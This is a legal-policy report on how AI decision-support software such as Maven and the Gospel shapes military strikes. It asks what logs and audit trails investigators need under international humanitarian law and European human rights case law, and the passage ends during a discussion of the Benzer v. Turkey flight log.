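# What AI systems in armed conflict must record so that deaths can be lawfully investigated

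## How AI enters decisions to strike or detain, and what an investigator needs to know

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, propose buildings and people to attack, estimate how many civilians a strike may kill, and pick out people to detain. The United States and Israel both say that a human decides on every strike, but much of what that person knows when deciding now comes through software.

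Two bodies of law apply to deaths resulting from these decisions. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs who and what a force may attack and how it must treat detainees. Human rights law, which rests on treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights, protects life and liberty and often obliges a state to investigate a death. The investigator has to establish what happened, judge whether the state had good grounds for using force, and identify those responsible. Where software helped to choose the target, the investigator must find out what the software showed, who saw it, and what that person did next.

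### Software that advises and weapons that choose

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes or ranks targets, people or actions for a human to decide on. An autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, say the two kinds of system differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system can lead to a death only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. An investigator of an autonomous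 weapon therefore looks mainly at decisions people took before the launch, such as the types of target, the area and the duration they set. With decision support, the investigator needs to examine decisions throughout the planning of the strike.

The same weapon can fire on a person's decision or by itself, depending on its mode. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. When a Patriot battery has fired, the investigator has to know which mode the crew had selected.

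### One strike, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an air force bombs a farm warehouse on the edge of a town because its analysts believe fighters store rockets there. The warehouse burns, and nine people die in the house next door.

The case starts weeks earlier, when armed forces collect intelligence such as drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls. They gather far more than people can review. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, therefore review the video and images first. In the invented case, a model labels a lorry outside the warehouse as a rocket carrier. An analyst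 then looks at the label but probably never sees the hours of footage in which the model marked nothing.

The next step is target nomination, in which a person or a machine proposes a person or object to be considered for attack. Software can nominate by correlation, for example by listing the warehouse because lorries that stopped there had also stopped at two known depots. Blanchard and Bruun describe the same method applied to people, where a system flags someone because data on his daily movements resemble those of existing suspects. The best-known system that deals with people is Lavender, an Israeli database of suspected militants. The output of such a system can be used for an arrest list as easily as a strike list. A detention doesn't require an estimate of blast damage, but an investigator still needs to know who checked the flag and who approved the arrest.

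In the verification step, an analyst tests the nomination against other evidence. Israel's military (IDF, 2024) states that its analysts must independently examine the basis of each software suggestion, and that an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. The known weakness of this step is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. The check is also not independent if the analyst tests the "rocket carrier" label only by watching the same video again, because the evidence still comes from one source.

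Planners then estimate the civilian harm. Software can combine population data, maps of infrastructure and models of blast. *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the cyber-intelligence expert Matías Rott, who gave the example of a building that aircraft could hit from either side. From one direction the blast reaches a neighbouring structure, and from the other it reaches open ground. *Deciding under algorithms*, a March 2026 post by the legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, uses the example of an electrical substation. A model of the grid can estimate how long the power would stay off and which hospitals and water pumps would lose it. Geairon also warns that wartime data omit much, including improvised repairs and informal supply routes, and that decision-makers can overlook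 harm the model does not represent. In the invented case, the software estimates that two people are in the house, because its population figures predate the arrival of a displaced family.

A military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful. AI has a smaller direct part in this step. The nearest example in Blanchard and Bruun's survey is a chatbot that a US start-up advertised as an aid to choosing munitions, purportedly trained on data that included military doctrine and humanitarian law. AI's indirect part is larger, because the lawyer reasons from facts that software has already filtered. If the lawyer is told that an attack will probably kill two people and it kills nine, the advice did not assess the attack that took place.

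The commander approves or refuses. According to CSIS, a user of the US Maven platform can pick a target that AI has detected, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reported that in March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that US forces were using AI over Iran and told the media that humans always make the final decision to engage.

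During the attack, software may track the target. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Decision support can be used at any step, but an autonomous weapon would operate only during the attack.

The last stage is post-strike assessment, where software can help to judge damage from images. In the invented case, the images show a destroyed warehouse and a fallen roof next door, but not the nine people under the roof. Unless somebody follows up, the file closes with no civilian deaths recorded, and planners may use that figure in their next estimate.

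Blanchard and Bruun stress that in real operations the phases overlap, loop back and sometimes run at the same time, so an investigator cannot assume that the verification on file came before the approval.

### Maven and the Gospel

The Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir, puts intelligence, AI detections and strike planning on one digital map for the US military. Aalok Mehta of CSIS called it "essentially an overlay" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Its components include target intelligence, command and control, and battle damage assessment (Defense One, 2026), and language models let users question the data in plain English. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with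 Iran, about 340 a day.

The Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, is Israeli military software that merges large datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine as possible military targets. The IDF first used it in an operation in 2021. In its public account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF defends the system, saying that it never selects targets and that its suggestions alone cannot justify a strike. However, *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, relays media reports that the output includes a likely number of civilian casualties and that the analyst merely confirms the target. The NZ Herald described a process in which a senior officer puts vetted recommendations into a "target bank". Information about a target can go out of date while the target is in the bank, so an investigator needs to know when it was last checked as well as whether it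 was checked.

The dispute over Israel's practice shows why an investigator needs the records of particular strikes. The IDF states that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm and military advantage for every attack. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when software produces targets by the thousand and officers approve them in seconds, a human signature reveals very little about who died or why. He adds that the law examines attacks one at a time and so misses the total harm. The documentary in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, some of whom described approving strikes on homes they knew were full of families. According to the Jerusalem Post, the disagreement is over the limits commanders set on civilian deaths, the reliability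 of the estimates, and what happened when an estimate came near the limit. The IDF's account is evidence of its rules, and the soldiers' testimony, though anonymous, is evidence of how people applied them, but neither can establish whether a particular house was a lawful target when it was struck.

Faster targeting also leaves fewer people who could serve as witnesses. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon official who praised Maven's record in Iran, has said that the work used to pass through eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Each transfer gave someone a reason to remember or write something down. A single platform could keep a far better record than those people did, if its operators configure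 it to.

### The three rules an investigator tests

International humanitarian law prohibits some attacks that kill civilians, but not all. An investigator tests each attack against three rules, and the standard text of these rules is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States and Israel have not joined this treaty, but both accept the core of the rules as customary law.

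Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An ordinary building becomes a military objective when its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty to take precautions requires a force to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose the weapon, timing and angle of attack so as to avoid civilian harm or keep it to a minimum.

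All three are assessed from the position of the person who took the decision. The reasonable commander test is based on what a reasonable commander could have decided with the information available at the time. For the warehouse, proportionality therefore means weighing the rockets against the two deaths that planners expected, provided that two was a reasonable estimate. The other seven deaths are relevant to precautions, including whether someone could have watched the house for an evening or noticed how old the population data was. An empty warehouse would not by itself prove a breach of distinction if the evidence for rockets was good and the checks were serious.

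An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, sorts the possible findings by whether the attackers could have foreseen the harm. The harm may have been a risk that they foresaw and the law permitted. It may have come from something they could not reasonably have foreseen, which is arguably not a violation. Or they could have foreseen and prevented it, in which case it may be a violation. AI makes the sorting harder because its failures are difficult to predict, but it can also make some harm easier to foresee. In Geairon's substation example, once a model has displayed the hospital that will lose power, the commander can hardly claim not to have known about it.

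### What the investigator must find out

Five questions follow from these rules, and software complicates each of them.

- What struck, and what was it aimed at? The investigator needs the weapon, the aim point and the time, and for a weapon with an autonomous mode, the setting. A bomb that missed and a bomb that hit the wrong building on purpose lead to different inquiries.
- Who decided? Just Security points out that programmers and engineers now take decisions that shape the use of force, sometimes long before the event. The choice to display only detections above a certain confidence score may have been an engineer's, and the analyst at the screen may not have known of it.
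- What did they know, or have reason to know? This covers the picture on the screen, any warning beside it, and the person's training in the tool's limits. Public criticism counts too. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools in Israeli use in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and a commander who received that finding would struggle to call a later data error unforeseeable.
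- What could they have checked? The answer depends on the time they had, the other sources within reach, and whether the software let them open the evidence behind a suggestion. Seconds may be all that an incoming rocket allows. A warehouse under watch for weeks is another matter.
- Was the failure individual or systemic? Just Security suggests that incidents involving AI are more likely to arise from collective failures, such as poor training, thin testing or reliance on one kind of data, than from one person's intent. One strike file seldom reveals this. The investigator has to compare it with others that relied on the same model and the same data.

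### Log, audit trail, traceability, explanation

Logs help answer these questions. A log is a time-stamped record that a system makes automatically when an event happens. In the warehouse case, one log entry might show that at 14:02 on 3 May, version 7 of the vision model labelled an object in a specific video frame "rocket carrier" with a score of 0.71.

An audit trail is the linked set of logs and documents that lets someone follow a decision from the first data to the final act. In this case, it would link the log entry to the video, the analyst's note, the estimate of two deaths, the lawyer's advice, the commander's approval and the release of the bomb. If the analyst's note doesn't identify the video frame, an investigator can't follow the trail from one to the other, even if the other logs survive.

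Traceability is the ability to connect an outcome to the data, model version, settings and people that produced it. It depends on an audit trail and on people who understand the system well enough to read the trail. If the log omitted the version number and engineers replaced version 7 of the model a week after the strike, the investigator would have the system's label but could not tell which model had produced it.

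An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, produced by the model itself or by a separate method. Many models are "black boxes", meaning that users can see the input and the output but not how one led to the other. An explanation of the 0.71 score might highlight the long cylinders on the back of the lorry. If those turn out to be irrigation pipes, the investigator has a plausible reason for the model's mistake, but still needs the audit trail to learn whether anyone looked at the picture before the bomb fell.

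## The legal duty to investigate deaths in armed conflict

Human rights law and humanitarian law both impose a duty to investigate deaths in armed conflict, though they differ on which deaths trigger it. The most detailed rules come from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Its leading judgments on deaths in war concern soldiers, bombs and missiles. None deals with software that proposes targets, so any implications for logs have to be inferred from what the Court has required of other evidence.

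### Where the duty comes from

Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life. It permits lethal force only when "absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to lawfully put down a riot or insurrection. The article does not mention investigations. The Court derived the duty to investigate in earlier cases and restated it for war in *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011), about Iraqis who died during the British occupation of Basra. It reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would have no practical effect without a procedure for reviewing whether a killing was lawful. The Court repeated this passage in 2014 when it ruled on a death at a Dutch-run checkpoint in Iraq. *ECHR, Jaloud v. The Netherlands*, Khairullin's case study for the casebook of the International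 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reproduces it. Once the authorities learn of such a death, they must act on their own initiative, and they cannot satisfy the duty by paying damages.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, but both have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty whose Article 6 prohibits arbitrary killing. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interpreted that article in General Comment 36 (2018). In the Committee's view, Article 6 continues to apply in armed conflict alongside humanitarian law, and states must investigate alleged or suspected violations. They should also, in general, disclose how they identify military targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. The Committee's interpretations are influential, but they do not bind states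 in the way that a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the losing state.

The Minnesota Protocol (2016) is the United Nations' manual for investigating potentially unlawful deaths. It is not a treaty, but it gives practical guidance on handling bodies, scenes, witnesses and documents, including how to keep the chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. It recommends a graduated response to attacks during hostilities. When an attack appears to have caused casualties, the force should assess the facts, including how accurate the targeting was. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, the Protocol calls for a full investigation, and if a lesser breach of humanitarian law is suspected, it calls for at least further inquiry. All of these steps require a record of what the force meant to hit.

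In humanitarian law, the duty follows from the obligation to punish war crimes. *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, Rešlová's study in the ICRC casebook, reproduces the Court's summary of the rules. In wars between states, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I require states to investigate and prosecute "grave breaches", such as the wilful killing of protected persons. A customary rule extends the duty to war crimes in conflicts with armed groups. Commanders also have a duty to act against subordinates who break the law.

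These treaties contain little guidance on how to investigate. In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, published *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* (international humanitarian law) to provide more. The guidelines adopt the principles of independence, impartiality, thoroughness and promptness, with a modified form of transparency, and explain how to apply them in war.

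The duty to investigate depends on the type of violation suspected, according to *Investigations into Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Simmons, 2022), a brief for the Center for Civilians in Conflict. States must open a criminal investigation into any possible war crime. They must also effectively investigate other possible violations, such as a failure to take feasible precautions, but these investigations may be administrative. Simmons recommends investigating lawful civilian harm too, because it can reveal faulty assumptions or intelligence.

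The two bodies of law differ mainly in what triggers the duty to investigate. Under Article 2, a death caused by state agents is in principle enough, whereas humanitarian law requires an investigation only where there is a possible violation. The European Court of Human Rights confirmed in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) that the Convention duty is broader.

The trigger in humanitarian law also has a practical weakness, because suspicion depends on what the force knows. A force that relied on the warehouse file, which recorded no civilian deaths, would have no reason to suspect anything. Simmons warns states against judging allegations only by their own information, since operational data can contain mistakes and civilians may know of harm that the military missed.

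### What makes an investigation effective

An effective investigation must be capable of establishing the facts, determining whether the force was justified, and identifying and, if appropriate, punishing those responsible. The Court calls this an obligation of means. An investigation that takes every reasonable step satisfies it even without identifying the person responsible, but one that leaves important evidence unexamined can fail even if its conclusion is right. The Court considers adequacy, independence, promptness, and public scrutiny with access for the family together, because a weakness in one may matter less when the others are strong.

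#### Adequacy

The requirement that an investigation be adequate bears most directly on records. The authorities must take every reasonable step they can to secure the evidence and base their conclusions on a thorough, objective and impartial analysis of everything relevant. Any deficiency may breach Article 2 if it undermines the investigation's ability to establish the cause of death or the person responsible. In the checkpoint case, *Jaloud v. the Netherlands*, the Court found a breach partly because important documents never reached the judges and bullet fragments went missing.

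The inquiry must also look beyond the person who fired to the surrounding circumstances, including the planning and control of the operation, where this is necessary to decide whether the state met its duty to protect life. The Court established this principle in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), after British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. In the warehouse case, planning would include the vision model's settings and the outdated population data, though the Court has not ruled on such material.

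For strikes where a force has no people on the ground, Simmons advises investigators to review footage from before and after the strike, as well as the sources, quality and analysis of the intelligence. They need any information that "may explain the gap between anticipated and actual outcomes".

A duty to secure evidence assumes that the evidence exists. Whether a state must also create records before anyone has died is harder to settle. *The United Kingdom's Obligation to Investigate, Record and Report Civilian Casualties* (2021), which law researchers from the Cambridge Pro Bono Project wrote for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, supports such a duty. It argues that a duty to investigate civilian casualties implies a duty to record them, since a state cannot investigate deaths it has not noticed.

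The British government considers it has no legally enforceable duty of this kind. It has claimed that about 1,700 British air strikes in the Syrian conflict since 2014 caused one known civilian death, a figure that non-governmental organisations and some members of the US-led coalition dispute. The Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war found that officials had spent more time discussing which department should be responsible for the issue of civilian casualties than finding out how many there were.

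The Cambridge argument concerns casualty counts, but it could arguably be extended to software logs. Simmons puts recording first among the stages of an investigative system and says that states must make reasonable arrangements for foreseeable problems. A dispute over what the software showed is foreseeable, and logging is automatic. However, the Court has refused to reduce the duty to a checklist. A missing log would probably not breach Article 2 by itself, but it might if investigators could not establish who was responsible without it.

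#### Independence

Investigators must have no hierarchical or institutional connection with those implicated, and they must also be independent in practice.

The Court applied this test to a war in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered US aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had hijacked near Kunduz. Villagers had gathered to take the fuel, and the dead included the applicant's two sons, aged 12 and 8. The Court accepted that military police under the same overall German command could investigate. It did not want to exclude commanders altogether from inquiries into their subordinates, because humanitarian law gives commanders duties in such inquiries. But it objected to the colonel taking part in interviews and visits. It still found that the investigation met the test, mainly because the colonel could not have tampered with the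 decisive evidence.

Independent investigators therefore need records that the unit under investigation cannot alter or delete. The engineers who maintain a targeting system should not be able to alter or delete them either, if their settings may have contributed to the death.

#### Promptness

Investigators must start quickly and proceed with reasonable speed, although the Court accepts that conditions may delay them. German soldiers reached the site of the Kunduz strike nearly eleven hours after the bombs fell and came under fire there. The Court held that nobody could realistically have expected them sooner. It would have preferred the military police to join the first visit, for the sake of independence, but they were still travelling from another base and waiting would have caused a delay.

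Automatic records lessen this problem because a log made during the strike does not depend on anyone reaching the scene. But the log must be kept until somebody asks for it. A family in a besieged town may take months to make a complaint, and if the log were automatically deleted after thirty days, even a willing investigator could not secure it.

#### Public scrutiny and family access

The public must be able to scrutinise the investigation to a sufficient degree, which varies from case to case. The family must have access to the investigation to the extent necessary to protect its legitimate interests. This does not give the family a right to every document, since some material is sensitive. Simmons accepts redactions for national security, fair trials and other proceedings, but not a blanket refusal to release anything about an investigation. The Cambridge researchers find a strong presumption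 in favour of disclosing information about possible violations.

How a force organises its records affects what it can release. If a single file contains a sensor's secret range along with the time of the strike and the reason for choosing the building, officials may withhold all of it. Storing those details in separate fields makes it easier to tell a bereaved family why the building was chosen while keeping the sensor's range secret.

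#### How much allowance to make for war

The duty continues during armed conflict, but the Court says it must apply the duty realistically. Investigators may use less effective methods or wait when danger forces them to, but they must still take every reasonable step they can.

Judges disagree about how far this allowance should go. In *Jaloud*, seven judges agreed that the Netherlands had breached Article 2 but thought the Court had scrutinised the investigation too closely. The Court faulted an autopsy at an Iraqi hospital for its brevity and because no qualified Dutch official was present. The seven replied that, according to the Dutch government, the Iraqi authorities had excluded Dutch personnel, who also feared being taken hostage. The judges also doubted that investigators should have separated the witnesses to the shooting, because those witnesses were still guarding the checkpoint.

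Their objection is strong when the evidence is a body in a hostile town, but weaker when it is a record on a headquarters server, which nobody has to risk their life to collect. A laptop at a forward base with no reliable connection falls in between.

### When the duty applies abroad

A state owes Convention rights to people within its "jurisdiction", which normally means its own territory. The Court has made exceptions where a state effectively controls foreign land, holds someone in custody abroad, or has taken responsibility for security in an area, as Britain did in Basra. In *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001), about a NATO air strike in Yugoslavia, the Court held that killing people from the air did not by itself bring them within the attacker's jurisdiction.

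*Georgia v. Russia (II)*, in January 2021, extended this reasoning to the five-day war of August 2008. The Court held that armies fighting for territory "in a context of chaos" control neither the area nor the people in it, so Russia had no jurisdiction over the people its attacks hit during the fighting. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German legal blog, the Court also said that it lacked a legal basis to assess active hostilities abroad. It still held that Russia should have investigated deaths from those five days. The Court treats the duty to investigate as "detachable" from the rest of Article 2, so the duty can bind a state even when the death occurred outside its jurisdiction.

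*Hanan*, decided a month later, shows how this can happen. In an earlier case about murders in Cyprus, the Court had held that a state creates the necessary link with the victim's family when it opens its own criminal investigation. Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom intervened in *Hanan*, arguing that this rule could discourage states from opening investigations and from joining multinational missions. The Court declined to apply the rule to a UN-mandated operation outside the Convention's territory. It instead based the link on a combination of "special features". Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers in Afghanistan, and both international and German law required it to investigate. States that contribute troops to UN-authorised missions commonly keep that jurisdiction, so the reasoning could cover many other deployments.

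In July 2025, *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* narrowed the chaos exception. France and the United Kingdom had urged the Court to keep the exception, while Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Spain argued that planned fire across a border is itself a form of control over people (Khachatryan, 2025, *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*). The Court found that Russia's attacks between 2014 and 2022 were extensive and strategically planned, "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". It held that by planning and carrying out these attacks to take and hold Ukrainian territory, Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people affected, and that they were within its jurisdiction.

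Khachatryan concludes that sustained, organised attacks are now enough. The Court's wording is narrower because it links the attacks to Russia's aim of taking territory. A state that bombs an armed group abroad without trying to hold land can still argue that *Banković* protects it. Nakashidze (2025), in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore*, leaves open whether the Court's new readiness to apply humanitarian law will last beyond this case.

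The emphasis on planning may matter for AI-assisted strikes. A force that uses weeks of surveillance to select buildings and keeps them in a target bank would struggle to describe its later attacks on them as chaos, and its own logs could prove that it planned the attacks.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025) reports that about 9,500 applications from individuals affected by the conflicts in Ukraine were pending when the Court delivered the judgment. More than 500 relatives of those who died on flight MH17, the airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, have also applied. The Court can examine Russia's conduct only up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention.

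#### States that reject human rights obligations abroad

Under the Covenant, a state must secure rights to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States says both conditions must be met and that the treaty therefore does not govern its conduct abroad. The word "and" supports this reading. The Human Rights Committee says either condition is enough, because otherwise a state could do abroad what the treaty forbids at home. General Comment 36 extends the right to life to people outside a state's territory if the state's military activities affect their lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

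In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice rejected Israel's argument that its human rights treaties did not apply there, as Rešlová's extracts record. An advisory opinion has legal authority but does not bind a state as a judgment would.

No international human rights court has jurisdiction over the United States or Israel. For a US strike in Iran, the United States accepts a duty to investigate under humanitarian law and its own military rules, and a suspected violation triggers that duty.

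### Which body of law should define the duty

In *Hanan*, France, Norway and the United Kingdom argued that humanitarian law should determine both when a state must investigate and what the investigation must include. They relied on *lex specialis*, the principle that a specific rule takes priority over a general one. They said states had deliberately chosen not to require an inquiry into every death in war, and the Court should not add that requirement. France and the United Kingdom objected that requiring strict independence would exclude commanders from a task that humanitarian law assigns to them. The United Kingdom added that Additional Protocol II, which covers conflicts within a state, requires independence in prosecutions but does not mention transparency or the involvement of relatives. The three governments also raised practical limits, saying that military police may live alongside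 the soldiers they investigate and that a small contingent has few investigators.

The Open Society Justice Initiative, Rights Watch (UK) and an institute at the Università Cattolica in Milan took the opposite view, that references to humanitarian law should not lower human rights standards. The University of Essex's Human Rights Centre took a middle position, accepting that humanitarian law might significantly change a state's human rights obligations, provided that the state invoked it.

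The Court avoided choosing between the two bodies of law. It found no substantive conflict between them on what an effective investigation requires, and it applied its own case law, which already allows for the conditions of war. The 2019 guidelines support that finding, since they use much the same principles. The dispute over the quality of an investigation is therefore smaller than it appears from the governments' arguments, but the choice of law still affects how many deaths a state must investigate and what families can learn. A force that accepted only the humanitarian-law duty would still need records good enough for a war-crimes inquiry, though investigators might ask for them less often.

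There is a wider disagreement about whether the killing itself is lawful. Humanitarian law allows a force to attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, but such an attack may serve none of the three purposes for which Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2025 that humanitarian law never entirely displaces the Convention and that judges should interpret the two in harmony as far as possible. It did not decide how to treat a killing that complies with humanitarian law but not with Article 2.

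In war, a state may derogate from the Convention, or formally suspend some of its obligations, and Article 15 then makes an exception for deaths from "lawful acts of war". Nakashidze notes that states do not typically derogate for wars abroad, and Russia had not done so. France and the United Kingdom argued in *Hanan* that state practice allows states to use the exception even without formal notice.

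The Court did not need to settle the matter for MH17. It accepted that the crew who launched the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Their launcher, operating without the rest of its system, marked every aircraft as a "foe" unless it recognised the aircraft as one of its own side's military planes. The Court concluded, partly from Russia's silence, that nobody had checked the target by other means. The attack therefore violated humanitarian law as well as the Convention.

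The judges did not decide whether attacking civilians through an honest and reasonable error always violates the rule of distinction. They would need to decide this only if a state could show that such an error had occurred, and an important consideration would be whether those in charge had done everything feasible to verify the target. A state whose commander attacked because software mistook irrigation pipes for rockets might argue that the error did not violate the rule, but it would need evidence of what its analysts checked before the bomb fell.

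## How courts have ruled when military records were kept, lost, withheld or never made

Evidence of what soldiers and analysts checked before an attack is usually in the military's own records. Four cases show how judges respond when those records are good, incomplete, hidden or missing. They involved radio recordings from Afghanistan, a list of guards who had fired at a car in Iraq, a Turkish flight log, and intelligence that the Dutch state thought it must once have had. The European Court of Human Rights decided the first three under Article 2 of the Convention. A civil court in The Hague decided the fourth, a compensation claim, under humanitarian law.

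### Records kept: the Kunduz air strike

*Hanan v. Germany* concerned an airstrike on hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz. The extracts from the judgment that Rešlová reproduces give an almost hour-by-hour account. At about 8 p.m. an informant told the German base about the hijacking. A surveillance aircraft found the tankers at about 12.15 a.m., stuck on a sandbank, and sent back video of several vehicles and numerous people. It ran low on fuel half an hour later and left. The German colonel then declared "troops in contact", although his soldiers had not literally met the enemy, and two F-15 fighters arrived. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but the colonel refused. They dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1.49 a.m.

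Germany's Federal Prosecutor General focused on what the colonel believed when he gave the order and how many people the bombs had killed or injured. The prosecutor had good evidence of the colonel's belief. The radio traffic between the command centre and the pilots did not suggest that the colonel expected civilian casualties. The colonel's staff had called the informant at least seven times, and the informant had said that only insurgents were present. His description matched the video.

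The evidence on the number of victims was poor. Villagers had removed the bodies within hours, and investigators could not exhume them or test DNA because of local religious and social customs. Reports put the number of dead between 14 and 142. The prosecutor settled on about fifty people killed or injured and dropped the case in April 2010.

The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It gave great weight to the radio recordings and the thermal images from the F-15s, which "could not be tampered with" and which the authorities had "secured immediately". That evidence outweighed the colonel's part in the early interviews. The Court said that establishing the number and status of the victims would normally be an essential part of such an investigation, but it accepted the uncertainty in this case, partly because the colonel's criminal liability depended on what he had believed.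 It also held that investigators had reliably established how the colonel had verified the target and reached his decision.

The recordings helped Germany because they were made during the strike and secured before any suspect could interfere with them. But they were better evidence of what the colonel saw and heard than of who was on the sandbank. The pilots could not tell Taliban fighters from civilians by their clothes. To establish what the informant had said, the prosecutor relied on a captain, the only other person present when the information came through.

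Good records also did not settle whether the order was right. A German parliamentary commission concluded that the colonel had broken some of the mission's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, though it found his decision understandable. The prosecutor considered those rules irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan thought it should have been apparent that many civilians were present.

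### Records lost: the checkpoint in Iraq

In *Jaloud v. the Netherlands*, useful records existed but did not reach the judges. Early on 21 April 2004, people in a passing car fired at Iraqi guards at a checkpoint in south-eastern Iraq and drove away. A Dutch lieutenant arrived with a patrol. About fifteen minutes later, a Mercedes approached at speed, hit a barrel and kept going. The lieutenant fired 28 rounds at it, and some of the Iraqi guards may have fired too. A passenger, 29-year-old Azhar Sabah Jaloud, died of his wounds.

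The Dutch courts needed to know who had hit him and whether the lieutenant had used too much force. The lieutenant's instructions told him to fire only aimed shots, to fire no more than necessary and to stop as soon as the situation allowed. According to the judgment, which Khairullin excerpts, three pieces of evidence could have helped:

- **The guards' statements.** Dutch military police questioned the Iraqi guards and made an official record. The appeal court in Arnhem never received it. The report in its file stated only that the guards had provided "no pertinent information".
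- **The list of shooters.** The lieutenant obtained a list of the guards who had fired and how many rounds each had used. Nobody added it to the file.
- **The bullet fragments.** Fragments from the body went missing, and nobody could explain how.

The appeal court accepted that the lieutenant had mistaken friendly fire from across the road for an attack and believed he was defending himself. It did not decide whether he had fired too many shots or stopped in time.

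The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the appeal court could not properly assess the force he used without the guards' statements. It thought the list might also have been useful, especially for comparison with those statements. It found the failure to store and examine the fragments properly unacceptable, "whether or not" they could have yielded useful information. A state therefore cannot excuse losing physical evidence simply by arguing that it would probably have shown nothing.

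The Court unanimously found a violation. Besides the missing list, its reasons included the poor autopsy and the failure to stop the lieutenant from conferring with other witnesses during the six hours before investigators questioned him. Because the Court listed these failings together, the judgment does not establish that a missing list would be enough by itself. The finding did not require bad faith, since the Court accepted that there was no suggestion of foul play by any Dutch soldier.

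The seven judges who thought the Court's scrutiny too exacting also relied on the lieutenant's good faith. He had reported the shooting himself and taken full responsibility from the start, and they saw no attempt to manipulate the evidence. But they did not defend the handling of the list or the statements, which only had to be added to the file, so their criticism does little to weaken the ruling on documents.

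### Records withheld: two villages in Turkey

The clearest ruling on a hidden military record is the European Court of Human Rights' *Benzer and Others v. Turkey* (2013). On 26 March 1994, explosions destroyed much of Kuşkonar and Koçağılı, two villages in south-eastern Turkey, and killed 38 people, most of them children, women or elderly. Survivors said military aircraft had bombed them. The government blamed the PKK, the Kurdish armed group it was fighting in the region.

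For years prosecutors passed the file between offices without visiting the villages. In 2006 a military prosecutor asked the regional air force command whether it had flown over the villages that morning. The command replied that none of its aircraft had flown in the region that day, and he closed his inquiry eleven days later. In 2008 a civilian prosecutor asked the command and another air base for details of their flights, and both replied that they had found no records of any.

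In 2012 Turkey's Civil Aviation Directorate sent the civilian prosecutor a flight log of air force jets, and the villagers' lawyer forwarded a copy to the Court. It listed two missions on the morning of the attack. Two F-4s carrying MK83 bombs were over their target at 11.00, and two F-16s carrying MK82s were over theirs at 11.20.

The judges had to combine the log with other evidence, because it called the targets only "A" and "B" and did not name the air bases. The directorate's covering letter placed the targets ten nautical miles west and north-west of the city of Şırnak, which matched the positions of the villages. The times fitted the villagers' accounts of a late-morning attack. The bombs weighed 227 and 454 kilograms, and witnesses had described bombs as large as a table.

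#### The consequences of withholding the log

The Court had asked Turkey for the complete investigation file in 2009, but the government did not supply or mention the log. When the villagers produced it, the government did not dispute that it was genuine or claim not to have known about it.

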